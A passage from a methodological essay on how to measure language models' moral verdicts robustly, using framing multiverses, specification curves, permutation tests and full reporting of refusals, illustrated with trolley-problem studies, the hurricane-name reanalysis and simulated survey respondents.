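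Preregistering the set answers part of the objection, since the researcher can't drop framings after the official run. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer another part when they respond to the worry that their method allows cherry-picking. They say researchers must justify every classification with evidence or theory, and publish the justification. This requirement exposes careless or absurd exclusions, but it works less well against a campaigner who has run a private pilot, because they can cite the hard cases as a respectable reason for leaving out almost any inconvenient framing.

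Readers need a bound over the framings that reasonable people would accept, which requires a better way of choosing framings. A bound over every possible prompt would be of little use because it would cover leading questions and nonsense.

### Remedies

Researchers could collect framings by giving 200 people a plain description of the case and asking each to put the question to a chatbot in their own words. Common wordings would appear often, so the share of framings that produce a verdict would estimate how often users get that verdict. This is the right quantity for claims about the advice a model gives. The method is weaker for claims about a model's values, because a popular wording can still be slanted. Activists could also skew the sample by volunteering in large numbers, and the description will influence what people write.

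It also matters whether people or models do the writing. The 15 models that Choi and colleagues tested chose the compromise and reframed options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. Human participants chose the human-written and GPT-5-written options about equally often. People and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. Still, letting a language model write an entire set would be risky.

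Opponents could also agree on a set of framings. The campaigner and a critic might each propose ten, and each might strike out a framing only for a reason they would also apply to their own. A verdict that holds across the framings both accept is hard for either side to dismiss. If they accept few in common, they can publish separate results for the shared framings, the campaigner's and the critic's. This directly addresses one-sided omissions, but it requires a willing opponent, and the two may share an assumption that a third party would reject.

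Random sampling is the only one of these remedies that gives the kind of bound Thomas and colleagues ask for. Simonsohn and colleagues already recommend drawing analyses at random when the full set is too large to run. For framings, researchers would publish a generator, such as lists of openings, viewpoints, questions and answer formats together with a rule for combining them, and then draw from it at random. If n random framings all give the same usual verdict, the 95% upper limit on the proportion q of the generator's framings that would give another is the solution of

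(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

If 48 of 60 verdicts are "impermissible", the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points and a margin of about 10 points either way.

The bound covers only what the generator can produce, so a campaigner could still rig the lists. The campaigner could also repeat the draw until it gave the desired result. Suppose 20% of the generator's framings yield "permissible" and the campaigner, who wants that verdict, draws ten at a time. A single draw has a 3% chance of containing at least five of these framings, but 50 draws have an 81% chance of producing at least one such set. Researchers can prevent this by registering the generator first and letting a later public event, such as a lottery result, determine the draw.

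A language model can generate the framings if people check them. Reviewers checked 100 model-written rewrites for van Nuenen and Sachdeva. None changed the core conflict, and 94% passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording. If those 100 were a random sample, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share of all rewrites that reviewers would say changed the conflict. Reviewers from opposing sides would make such a check more convincing.

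Weighting can reduce the effect of padding the set with near-copies of one question. Researchers sort the framings into families, average the verdict shares within each family, and then average the families. Suppose the model gives the favourable verdict in 70% of runs on each of four questions asking whether an act is "permissible", "acceptable" and so on, and in 30% of runs on one question asking whether it is "wrong". The plain average is 62%, while the average of the two families is 50%. Adding more near-copies of the four questions, also at 70%, would raise the plain average but not the family average.

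The campaigner could raise the average to 57% by counting "permissible" and "acceptable" as separate families. Software can flag prompts with similar wording, much as the registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate registrations. But similar wording can have opposite meanings, as with "permissible" and "impermissible". A sounder method would group framings that shift a model's verdicts in the same way on other dilemmas, so that the verdicts under study couldn't influence the grouping. Researchers should register the weights and also publish the unweighted average.

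These remedies work best together. Opponents can write the lists for the generator and agree on the families, and a public random draw can then select the framings. Type U choices, such as translation or the viewpoint of a personal story, should each have their own set, because sampling cannot show whether they are morally relevant.

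## Running every framing and reporting all the answers

In 2013 Durante, Rae and Griskevicius reported that during the fertile days of their menstrual cycle, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. They found this pattern in a survey of 275 women, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.012). To test for it, they had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate when a woman's next period would begin, whether to count women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, and which women to exclude.

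In 2016 four other researchers listed reasonable alternatives for each decision, taking them where possible from papers by Durante and her collaborators. They considered five definitions of the fertile days, two ways to estimate the next period, three ways to sort women by relationship, three rules on irregular cycles and two on women who were unsure of their dates. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which they dropped 60 as inconsistent. Each of the other 120 produced a slightly different data set from the same survey answers. The published result was significant in only 7 of these data sets, and about 6 would be expected if there were no effect.

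They called this a multiverse analysis. It can also show which decision matters most. In a second survey, of 502 women, the same effect was significant in 88 of 210 data sets, but in only a minority of the data sets that counted women who were "dating or involved" as in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have removed the ambiguity about who was in a relationship.

### New answers for every framing

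All 120 data sets came from the same answers, and redefining the fertile days could not change what a woman had said about religion. In a study of moral verdicts, researchers make most of the choices before they collect the data. Each framing needs its own runs, so the verdict shares for two framings can differ by chance as well as because of the wording. Adding a framing later is also harder than reprocessing the women's answers, because it requires new runs, which are impossible once the provider has withdrawn the model.

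Choices about collecting data can still belong in a multiverse. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2020 version of the method that compares real data sets gathered in different ways. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise urge researchers to treat how they elicit a verdict as an experimental factor.

A harder problem is that the choice of framing may change what is being measured. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, distinguishes two possibilities. A model may have a stable disposition that each wording measures with some distortion, in which case 24 framings give 24 imperfect measurements of one thing. Or it may construct each answer from the contents of the prompt, in which case the framings measure 24 different things and their average describes only that set of framings. Himmelreich's data fit either possibility. Researchers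 would run the framings the same way in both cases but would have to interpret the results differently.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants a model's verdict on whether it is permissible for a doctor to help a terminally ill patient die. The researcher first lists the choices the study requires and the reasonable options for each.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Question | "Is it permissible?"; "Is it wrong?"; "Which is right: permissible or impermissible?"; "Which is right: acceptable or unacceptable?" |
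| Viewpoint | The doctor tells the story; someone else tells it |
| Order | The two possible answers in either order |
| Labels | Yes and no; A and B |

The second step is to cross them, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The third is to drop those that make no sense. "Yes" does not answer a "which" question, so the last two questions work only with letters, which removes 8 combinations and leaves 24 framings. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method for several disciplines, stresses that researchers have to judge whole combinations, because two options that are sound separately can be unsound together. It also recommends documenting the rejected combinations and preregistering the rest.

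Next, the researcher runs each cell (one framing of one dilemma, given to one model) many times, say 100. The software should send the requests in random order. If one framing ran entirely on Monday and another entirely on Tuesday, an overnight change in the provider's service would look like an effect of wording.

The researcher then sorts the replies and publishes every cell, including those that failed, with the full prompt, the model snapshot, the dates, the number of replies in each category and the replies themselves. Linde and colleagues note that published papers rarely mention when statistical software crashes or gives no usable estimate under some settings. Moral prompts can also fail. With OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, the hidden reasoning counts towards the limit on reply length, so a low limit may leave no room for a verdict.

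### Four wordings of two dilemmas

A small multiverse of this kind has tested a published claim about the morality of OpenAI's models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) used two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The utilitarian answer to both is "yes", because acting minimises deaths.

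Pfeffer and colleagues' first prompt read "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt followed the same pattern. GPT-4o said yes in 41.5% of 1,000 runs on the trolley problem and in none on the footbridge problem. For o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, the figures were 99.2% and 40.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues described this as clear evidence of a shift in ethical stance, and asked whether models that are better at logic are also more susceptible to utilitarian arithmetic. They acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts.

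Himmelreich did so in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so the study used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which answer directly, and o3-mini and o3, which reason first. It kept the original wording and added three others. One asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", one described the case instead of naming it, and one asked whether the act was morally permissible. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of 100 runs that produced a yes, a no, or neither.

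| Model | Original | Reversed order | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trolley** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 14 / 17 / 69 | 14 / 14 / 72 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 12 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| o3 | 86 / 0 / 14 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 97 / 1 / 2 |
| **Footbridge** | | | | |
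| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

The claim did not hold for the trolley problem. When the prompt described the case but kept the question "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes every time. A lack of reasoning therefore can't explain its low rate of yes answers under the original wording.

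GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" every time without reasoning under the original prompt, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. When Himmelreich tried a version in which "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, GPT-4o-mini still answered "yes" in 91% of runs. Its answers on this dilemma seem to reflect a bias toward the word "yes" more than a preference for pulling the lever.

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low rate to safety refusals triggered by requests for advice, not to a moral objection. A result in the supplement complicates this explanation: when asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o gave a clear answer in 97% of runs and answered "no" in 59% of all runs. The main tables cover only four of the seven trolley wordings, so someone who read only those tables would conclude that GPT-4o's reluctance was nearly all evasion.

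The claim partly survived on the footbridge dilemma. With the case described, o3-mini said yes in 71% of runs and o3 in 43%, while the two models without reasoning never did. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning models tend to give more utilitarian answers here. That conclusion rests largely on one wording, though. Under the original wording all four models said yes in 7% of runs or fewer, and in a separate batch of 1,000 runs GPT-4o-mini's rate of 7.7% fell between o3-mini's 3.4% and o3's 10.2%. The highest rate in the footbridge results, 92%, also came from GPT-4o-mini, when the question was about permissibility. (This need not contradict its refusal to recommend pushing, since "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are different questions.)

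Himmelreich mostly changed one feature of the prompt at a time rather than testing every combination. Testing every combination of the order, the description and the question would take eight versions, and none of the prompts both described the case and asked about permissibility. On the footbridge dilemma, describing the case raised o3-mini's rate from 2% to 71%, and asking about permissibility raised it to 53%. The effect of doing both could be larger or smaller than that of either change alone. Himmelreich did not preregister the study but recommends that others preregister theirs.

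### Refusals and unclear answers

Pfeffer and colleagues' table reports that o1-mini refused the footbridge question in 33.1% of runs. Their chart leaves those runs out, because they put the refusals down to restrictions on violent content. This raises the share of "yes" considerably:

40.1 / (100 − 33.1) = 59.9%

Leaving refusals out is harmless only if the refused runs would have split the same way as the others. Himmelreich's footbridge results give little reason to expect that. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" cut o3-mini's refusals from 86% to 52%, and the additional answers were "no". Describing the case eliminated the refusals, and most of the answers were then "yes". Among runs with an answer, the share of "yes" was 14% under the original wording, 4% in reversed order and 71% with the case described. The first figure rests on only 14 runs.

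How often a model refuses also depends on whether the prompt forces a choice. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several older models refused more often when it did not. Llama2-13B refused 74% of such prompts on a task about offensiveness. A researcher who excludes refusals may therefore discard most of the runs for one framing and hardly any for another, then compare the remaining runs as if the samples were equivalent.

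It is debatable whether a refusal is evidence of a model's morals. Himmelreich argues that it is not, pointing out that GPT-4o often apologised for not answering and then discussed the dilemma at length. The opposing view is that declining to tell someone to kill may reflect moral training, and Pfeffer and colleagues allow that an evasive reply may acknowledge real ambiguity. Researchers can report their results without settling this by listing refusals and unclear answers as separate outcomes for every framing, so that readers who hold either view can use the figures.

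### Choices in the sorting rule

To report all the answers, researchers need a rule for telling a refusal from an unclear answer. Himmelreich compared two rules on 1,000 replies that GPT-4o gave to the original trolley prompt in a first batch, nine days before the runs in the table. Many replies began with an apology and went on to discuss the ethics of the case. Under one rule, meant to match Pfeffer and colleagues' practice, these counted as unclear answers, and 13.7% of replies were refusals. Under the stricter rule, any reply with the language of refusal counted as a refusal, and the share rose to 43.6%. The shares of "yes" (30.3%) and "no" (20.7%) were the same under both rules.

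The choice of rule becomes important if a researcher also drops refusals. The same 1,000 replies then support four different figures.

| Replies included in the total | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| All replies | 30% |
| All except refusals, under the lenient rule | 35% |
| All except refusals, under the strict rule | 54% |
| Only "yes" and "no" | 59% |

Someone could make GPT-4o look utilitarian by reporting only the last figure, or make it look like the opposite by reporting only the first. If ordinary code sorts the replies, researchers can try a new sorting rule without running the model again, which a new framing would require. They can apply several rules to the stored replies and publish all the results, as the 2016 team did with the survey answers.

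Small details of the code can affect the count. Himmelreich's program looked for phrases such as "I can't", but o3 writes curly apostrophes, which a search for straight ones would miss. Converting them to straight apostrophes changed the text of 134 of o3's replies. Other cases call for judgment. Some replies to the trolley prompt said yes but reported five deaths, although pulling the lever kills only one person. Himmelreich kept these as "yes" because the prompt did not specify which action's deaths to report, but another researcher might have discarded them as misreadings.

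Huang describes a similar ambiguity in 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that the software had flagged as refusals. In nearly all of them, the model engaged with the dilemma but declined to rate it on a numerical scale. Huang could not score these replies either way, but listing them as refusals would make the model look unwilling to discuss moral questions. Publishing the replies lets readers check such cases and classify them by their own rule.

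### What 600,000 calls cost

For one dilemma and one model, 24 framings with 100 runs each take 2,400 calls. The total grows quickly when a study covers more ground. With 5 models and 50 dilemmas it is

24 × 100 × 5 × 50 = 600,000 calls

This is feasible, since Huang completed more than twice as many calls. If each call uses 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $5, the study would cost $1,500. At ten calls a second, it would take about 17 hours. If the models reason at length and use 5,000 tokens per call, the cost rises to $15,000. If another model sorts free-text replies, each reply requires at least one more call. Linde and colleagues list such costs among the reasons why multiverse analysis remains rare in computational social science. These costs don't justify skipping the analysis when someone makes a claim about one model and one dilemma. The campaigner for assisted dying, for example,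 needs only the 2,400 calls.

One way to save money is to run each framing fewer times. Suppose the framings are a random sample from a larger pool, and the researcher wants the average verdict share over the whole pool. With F framings and n runs of each, the standard error of that average is

SE = √(σ² / F + w / (F × n))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true shares p across framings, and w is the average of p(1 − p) across the same framings. If the overall share is 50% and σ is 0.2, then w is 0.21.

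| Framings | Runs of each | Total calls | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100 | 2,400 | 4.2 points |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 5.0 points |
| 240 | 10 | 2,400 | 1.6 points |

Cutting the runs per framing by nine-tenths hardly affects the average, and using those runs for new framings improves it greatly. When a model in Huang's data rated the same dilemma in the same words several times, every answer was identical in 40% of cases, which may be why repeats often add little. But with 10 runs, the margin of error for a single framing near 50% is about 31 points either way, so a reader would learn very little from that cell about whether the campaigner's favourite prompt was unusual.

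A compromise is to run every cell 20 times and continue to 100 only if the verdicts differ. In Himmelreich's full results for the two dilemmas, 19 of 44 cells were unanimous after 100 runs, so this rule would have cut the number of calls by at least a third. But a cell with a 10% minority verdict will look unanimous after 20 runs about 12% of the time. Researchers should register the stopping rule along with the framings.

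Researchers can also run only some of the framings. A random subset still gives a fair estimate of the average, but it can easily miss rare results. If 2 of the 24 framings yield "permissible", a random 8 will include neither of them 43% of the time. A subset also makes it harder to see how choices interact, because some combinations of choices are never run. Short and colleagues mention software that predicts the missing results from those already computed. Such predictions are least reliable for a framing whose verdict differs from those of similar framings, which is the kind of framing that someone seeking a particular verdict looks for.

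Linde and colleagues prefer to select the most important combinations by hand, an approach that neuroscientists call a mini-multiverse. They concede that the selection is itself a researcher degree of freedom, so they want researchers to preregister it. Omitting a single question can hide how much a model's verdict depends on wording. In Himmelreich's footbridge results, GPT-4o-mini rejected the push in at least 93% of runs under every wording except the question about permissibility.

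## Drawing and testing a specification curve

A study with 24 framings produces 24 verdict shares, and a larger one can produce thousands. A specification curve plots them all in one chart, so readers can see where a published result falls among the others and which choices produced it. Simonsohn and colleagues introduced the chart together with a statistical test of the whole set of results, and demonstrated both on the dispute about hurricane names.

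### 1,728 analyses of the same storms

In 2014 Jung and colleagues reported that Atlantic hurricanes with more feminine names had killed more people. They proposed that such names sound less threatening, so people take fewer precautions. They analysed 92 hurricanes and left out the two deadliest, Katrina and Audrey. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, note that Jung and colleagues excluded these two storms after running the analysis with both included.

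The reanalysis covered five decisions, with a list of reasonable options for each. There were six rules for leaving out extreme storms, two measures of the name's femininity (a rating from 1 to 11, or simply male or female) and two types of regression, which estimates how deaths vary with the name when other factors stay the same. The other two decisions were which exact prediction to test and what else to control for. Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications.

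In the upper panel of the chart, each specification is a dot, and its height is the estimated number of extra deaths when a hurricane has a feminine name. The dots run from the lowest estimate to the highest, so they form a rising curve, and colour shows which are statistically significant. The lower panel has a row for every option, and marks below each dot show which options that specification used. If the marks in a row bunch at one end, that option tends to go with low or high estimates. *Specification curve analysis (SCA) tutorial* (2019) makes such patterns easier to spot by sorting the rows by how often each option appears among the notable results. Because 1,728 dots would be too crowded, the hurricane chart shows the 50 lowest, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest.

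The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. In 1,704 specifications the estimate had the sign Jung and colleagues had predicted, but only 37 of those results were significant. The few negative estimates required an unusual combination of options, such as using the logarithm of property damage and not controlling for the year. The journal had printed four letters from critics, each proposing a different analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that it could have printed nearly 1,700 letters reporting no significant effect and 37 replies reporting a significant one.

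### The permutation test

Every specification uses the same storms, so if feminine names happen to coincide with deadly storms in one analysis, they will in most of the others too. This makes two of these figures hard to interpret alone. The sign agrees in 1,704 of 1,728 specifications, which looks like strong support, but only 37 results (2%) are significant.

A permutation test shows what curves look like when names have no effect:

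1. The researchers summarise the real curve in one number, such as the 37 significant results.
2. They shuffle the names among the storms. Each storm keeps its deaths, damage and year but receives another storm's name, so any remaining link between names and deaths is accidental.
3. They run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and count the significant results that have the dominant sign, which is whichever sign most estimates in that data set share.
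4. They repeat the shuffle and the analyses 500 times.
5. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled data sets that match or exceed the real count.

The 37 significant results in the real data were not unusual, since 425 of the 500 data sets with shuffled names had at least that many (p = 425 / 500 = .85). The agreement on sign was not unusual either (p = .156), because shuffled data often produced curves that were almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative. The median estimate, 1.63 extra deaths, had p = .459.

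The joint test can be sound even when the individual analyses are not. In a simulation, Simonsohn and colleagues applied an unsuitable type of regression to data with no real effect. Each of five specifications gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. The joint test, which here used resampling instead of shuffling, had a false-positive rate at or just above 5%.

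Shuffling assumes that any storm could have received any name. This is doubtful for the hurricanes, because the same supplement notes that all names before 1979 came from one sex. Shuffling names only among storms from the same period would account for this.

The choice of summary number can also affect the conclusion. Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent employers fictitious CVs under distinctively Black names and other names. Applicants with Black names were called back less often, by a median of 3.1 percentage points, and 85 of 90 specifications were significant (p < .002). The original paper had also reported that a better CV helped applicants with Black names less than it helped other applicants. For that finding, the p-value was .03 using the median effect, .13 using the share of specifications with the predicted sign, and .162 using the share that also reached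 significance. Researchers who saw all three results before choosing could report whichever suited them, so they should register the summary number along with the specifications.

### An invented example with 24 framings

The following figures are invented. Researchers ask a model about a doctor who helps a terminally ill patient die at the patient's request. They cross two wordings, two option orders, two answer formats and three viewpoints, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 framings. On average, 54% of the answers amount to "permissible". Each choice moves that share by a fixed amount:

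- Asking "Is it permissible?" adds 25 points, and asking "Is it wrong?" subtracts 25.
- Asking for a label alone adds 10 points, and asking for a reason before the label subtracts 10.
- Listing the answer that means "permissible" first adds 5 points, and listing it last subtracts 5.
- The share falls by 5 points if the doctor tells the story, stays the same if an outsider does, and rises by 5 if the patient does.

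The table gives the share of "permissible" verdicts for each framing, treated here as exact.

| Question | Format | "Permissible" answer | Doctor | Outsider | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible? | Label alone | First | 89% | 94% | 99% |
| Is it permissible? | Label alone | Last | 79% | 84% | 89% |
| Is it permissible? | Reason, then label | First | 69% | 74% | 79% |
| Is it permissible? | Reason, then label | Last | 59% | 64% | 69% |
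| Is it wrong? | Label alone | First | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| Is it wrong? | Label alone | Last | 29% | 34% | 39% |
| Is it wrong? | Reason, then label | First | 19% | 24% | 29% |
| Is it wrong? | Reason, then label | Last | 9% | 14% | 19% |

A campaigner for assisted dying could report that the model answers that it is permissible in 99% of runs, while an opponent could report 9%. The campaigner could also make the claim look tested by reporting all six framings in which the question is "Is it permissible?" and the answer is only a label. The lowest share among those six is 79%, so the verdict would seem to hold when the order and viewpoint change. Someone who wanted to show that the model was undecided could report the average of 54%, although only three framings give a share between 40% and 60%.

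On the curve, the dots rise from 9% to 49%, jump to 59% and rise again to 99%. Twelve framings lie on each side of 50%. The median, 54%, falls in the gap, 5 points from the nearest framings. In the lower panel, every mark for "Is it wrong?" lies to the left of the gap and every mark for "Is it permissible?" lies to the right. The marks for format form alternating blocks, because asking for a label alone raises the share within each half without moving any framing across the gap. The marks for order and viewpoint are scattered along their rows.

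The chart therefore shows that the campaigner's six framings all come from one end of the curve and use the same wording. It also gives a reason to check whether this model tends to give affirmative answers, as some of Huang's models did.

Real curves often don't divide neatly by one analytic choice. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) plots 4,392 specifications that AI agents fitted to survey data on immigration and welfare. No single choice fully separates the positive results from the negative ones.

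### How much each choice matters

Eta squared, written η², is the share of the variance in the results that is due to one choice:

η² = (sum of squares for the choice) / (total sum of squares)

To calculate the total sum of squares, researchers square each framing's distance from the overall average and add up the squares. To calculate it for one choice, they first replace each framing's share with the average for the option it used, then do the same. The framings that ask "Is it permissible?" average 79% and those that ask "Is it wrong?" average 29%, so after the replacement all 24 values are 25 points from the overall average of 54%. The sum of squares for wording is 24 × 25² = 15,000.

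| Choice | Sum of squares | η² |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 24 × 25² = 15,000 | 0.82 |
| Format | 24 × 10² = 2,400 | 0.13 |
| Order | 24 × 5² = 600 | 0.03 |
| Viewpoint | 16 × 5² = 400 | 0.02 |
| Total | 18,400 | 1.00 |

Squaring makes large effects look larger. Wording moves the share by 50 points and viewpoint by 10, a ratio of 5 to 1, but the ratio of their sums of squares is more than 37 to 1. Order also moves the share by 10 points, but its η² is higher than viewpoint's because a third of the framings use the outsider's viewpoint, which leaves the share unchanged.

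The four values sum to 1 only because the effects in this example are additive. If the patient's viewpoint raised the share under one wording and lowered it under the other, part of the variance would come from the combination of the two choices, not from either one alone. Researchers should report this remainder, since a large one means the effect of one choice depends on the others.

Eta squared also depends on which options the researchers included. Suppose they had replaced "Is it wrong?" with "Is it acceptable?", and the model had treated it just like "Is it permissible?". The η² for wording would then be 0, and the η² for format would rise from 0.13 to 0.71, although the effect of format would still be 10 points either way. All 24 framings would also yield mostly "permissible" verdicts. A low η² for wording may only mean that the researchers tried similar wordings, so they should report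 the effects in percentage points as well.

Run-to-run variation adds to the total variation and can make an irrelevant choice look as if it matters. With 10 runs per framing, a choice among three viewpoints that had no real effect would still have an η² of about 0.016 on average, not far below the 0.02 in the table. Rerunning every framing unchanged shows how much of the variation is noise.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, did this for a model that judges other models' answers. GPT-4.1 compared two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, which combined two sets of criteria, two output formats and a task description that was either included or left out. Yorke ran every set at least twice at temperature 0. Rerunning the standard instructions moved the average score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome (a win for either side or a tie)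 on 21.2% of prompts. Switching to criteria that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, only 6.7 percentage points more than rerunning the two sets of instructions did on average.

Those criteria lowered the average score by only half a point, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The same could happen in a study of moral verdicts if each dot is an average over many dilemmas. The curve might be almost flat even though the verdicts on individual dilemmas changed with the framing. Researchers can guard against this by drawing a curve for each dilemma, or by reporting both the average and the number of verdicts that change.

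### Contrasts and single verdicts

A permutation test shuffles condition labels, so a moral study can use one when it claims a difference between conditions. Suppose researchers claim that a model judges harm by action more harshly than the same harm by omission. They write two versions of a case, one in which a nurse switches off a ventilator and one in which the nurse lets its battery run down. They present both versions in the same 24 framings and compare the two versions' shares of "permissible" verdicts in each framing.

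If the distinction made no difference to the model, the labels "action" and "omission" would be interchangeable within each framing. The researchers can test this by repeatedly swapping the labels at random and counting how often the split between the two versions is at least as uneven, in either direction, as in the real data. If the omission version has the higher share in 20 of the 24 framings, this would happen in about 0.15% of random swaps. That is good evidence that the distinction affects this model's answers in at least some of these framings.

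It is much weaker evidence about other wordings, because the 24 framings use only two wordings. If one wording makes omissions sound innocent, all 12 framings that use it will tend to agree. To account for this, the researchers could swap the labels for a whole wording at a time, but two wordings give only four patterns of swaps. The smallest possible p-value is then 2 / 4 = 0.5, however large the difference. The researchers need to test more wordings before they can generalise to others.

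Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show how misleading it can be to ignore such shared influences. They asked language models to play shoppers and say whether a message made them want to buy a product. To check the usual statistical tests, they split 50 paraphrases of a message about sneakers into two halves and tested whether the simulated shoppers preferred one half. Both halves described the same product, so the tests should have found a preference only 5% of the time. In some set-ups, tests that treated each shopper as independent evidence found one more than 80% of the time. All the shoppers had received the same paraphrases, so an appealing phrase swayed many of them at once.

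Their remedy is a permutation test that swaps the labels for one paraphrase at a time across all shoppers. Its false-positive rate stayed close to 5% with 50 shoppers. The test needs enough paraphrases, because five allow only 32 patterns of swaps, which makes the smallest possible two-sided p-value 2 / 32, or about 0.06. For nearly all ten models they tried, 20 paraphrases with 5 runs each were better at detecting a real difference than 5 paraphrases with 20 runs each. In the ventilator case, both versions go through the same framings, which removes any effect of wording that is equal for the two, but a wording that affects them differently would still distort the comparison.

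A single verdict has no natural null hypothesis. For the hurricanes, "no effect" meant zero extra deaths, but it is unclear what it would mean when 54% of a model's answers are "permissible". One could test whether the share differs from 50%, but a model that answers at random and a model whose answer depends entirely on the wording can both average 50%.

Such a test would also treat the framings as a random sample, although the researchers chose them. In the invented example, 12 of 24 framings lie above 50%. If the campaigner added two more wordings that behave like "Is it permissible?", 36 of 48 would lie above 50%. A test that treated the framings as independent draws would then give p < .001, even though the model had not changed.

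Researchers can shuffle the wording labels instead. The 24 framings form 12 pairs that differ only in wording, and "Is it permissible?" gives the higher share in every pair. Of the 4,096 ways to swap the labels within pairs, only two give a result this lopsided, so p is about .0005. This tests whether wording matters, not whether the model considers the act permissible. For a single verdict, the useful results are the curve itself and the size of each effect. If the framings are drawn at random from a published generator, researchers can add a confidence interval for the average across all the framings it can produce.

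### Simulated voters

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026), Crainic, Yee and Koh adapted the method to prompts as Prompt Specification Curve Analysis. They studied language models that stand in for survey respondents. Their method lists the defensible prompts, calculates η² for each choice, and tests whether one choice accounts for more variance than another. The choices were the model, its persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

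They applied it to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The grid had 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications. The result of interest was a contrast, the gap between simulated supporters of the two parties, so a permutation test made sense. The gap had the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two of the questions and 83% on the third, far above the threshold of about 49% that they derived from permutations.

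On gun control, framing accounted for the most variance (η² = 0.160), followed by the choice of model (0.065). On the other two questions, the choice of model accounted for the most. How much wording matters therefore depends on the topic, so its effect has to be checked separately for each question.

In the gun-control figures, no choice except framing exceeded 0.065, so the separate effects of all six choices account for at most 0.160 + 5 × 0.065 = 0.485 of the variance. More than half must come from combinations of choices or from variation that the six don't capture. In the invented example, a reader could predict every share from a list of four effects, but a similar list would not be enough here.

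The difference between framing and model on gun control was significant (p = .008). The usual form of the test assumes independent observations, but many of these specifications share a model or a framing, so the p-value may be too small.

The simulated voters were inaccurate even when results agreed across prompts. On the questions that Crainic et al. considered well posed, the partisan gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large among the simulated voters as among the real voters in the survey.

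### A curve narrower than its plan

A specification curve covers only the choices that its makers vary. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether models still behave safely inside a scaffold, software that calls a model several times and combines the results. The study ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. It is a rare case in which readers can compare a specification curve with its registered plan, although the benchmarks did not pose moral dilemmas.

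The plan listed 29 choices and called for about 1,000 to 2,000 specifications with 500 permutations. The paper's main curve has 18 specifications built from three choices: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and whether to count an answer as unsafe if the software could not read it. A second, exploratory curve has 384 specifications built from nine choices. Gringras lists the change as a deviation from the plan and acknowledges that the two curves cover only some of the planned choices.

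The main finding is that a scaffold called map-reduce lowered the overall share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and then merges the answers. The drop is significant in all 18 specifications in the main curve and in 233 of the 256 specifications in the exploratory curve that include map-reduce.

The specifications in the main curve all agree partly because of which benchmarks they include. Each uses all four benchmarks, all except the one for sycophancy, or all except the one for refusals. Map-reduce barely changed the sycophancy score and improved the refusal score, so leaving out either benchmark makes the overall loss larger. No specification leaves out TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, on which map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points. The separate benchmark scores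 imply that without TruthfulQA the overall loss would shrink to about 1.5 points, within the 2-point margin that the plan treated as negligible.

The main curve's 18 specifications leave out two other influential choices, so they don't show how sensitive the results were to measurement. In a separate experiment, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions and changing how answers were scored together moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Scoring refusals with a keyword search instead of a model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

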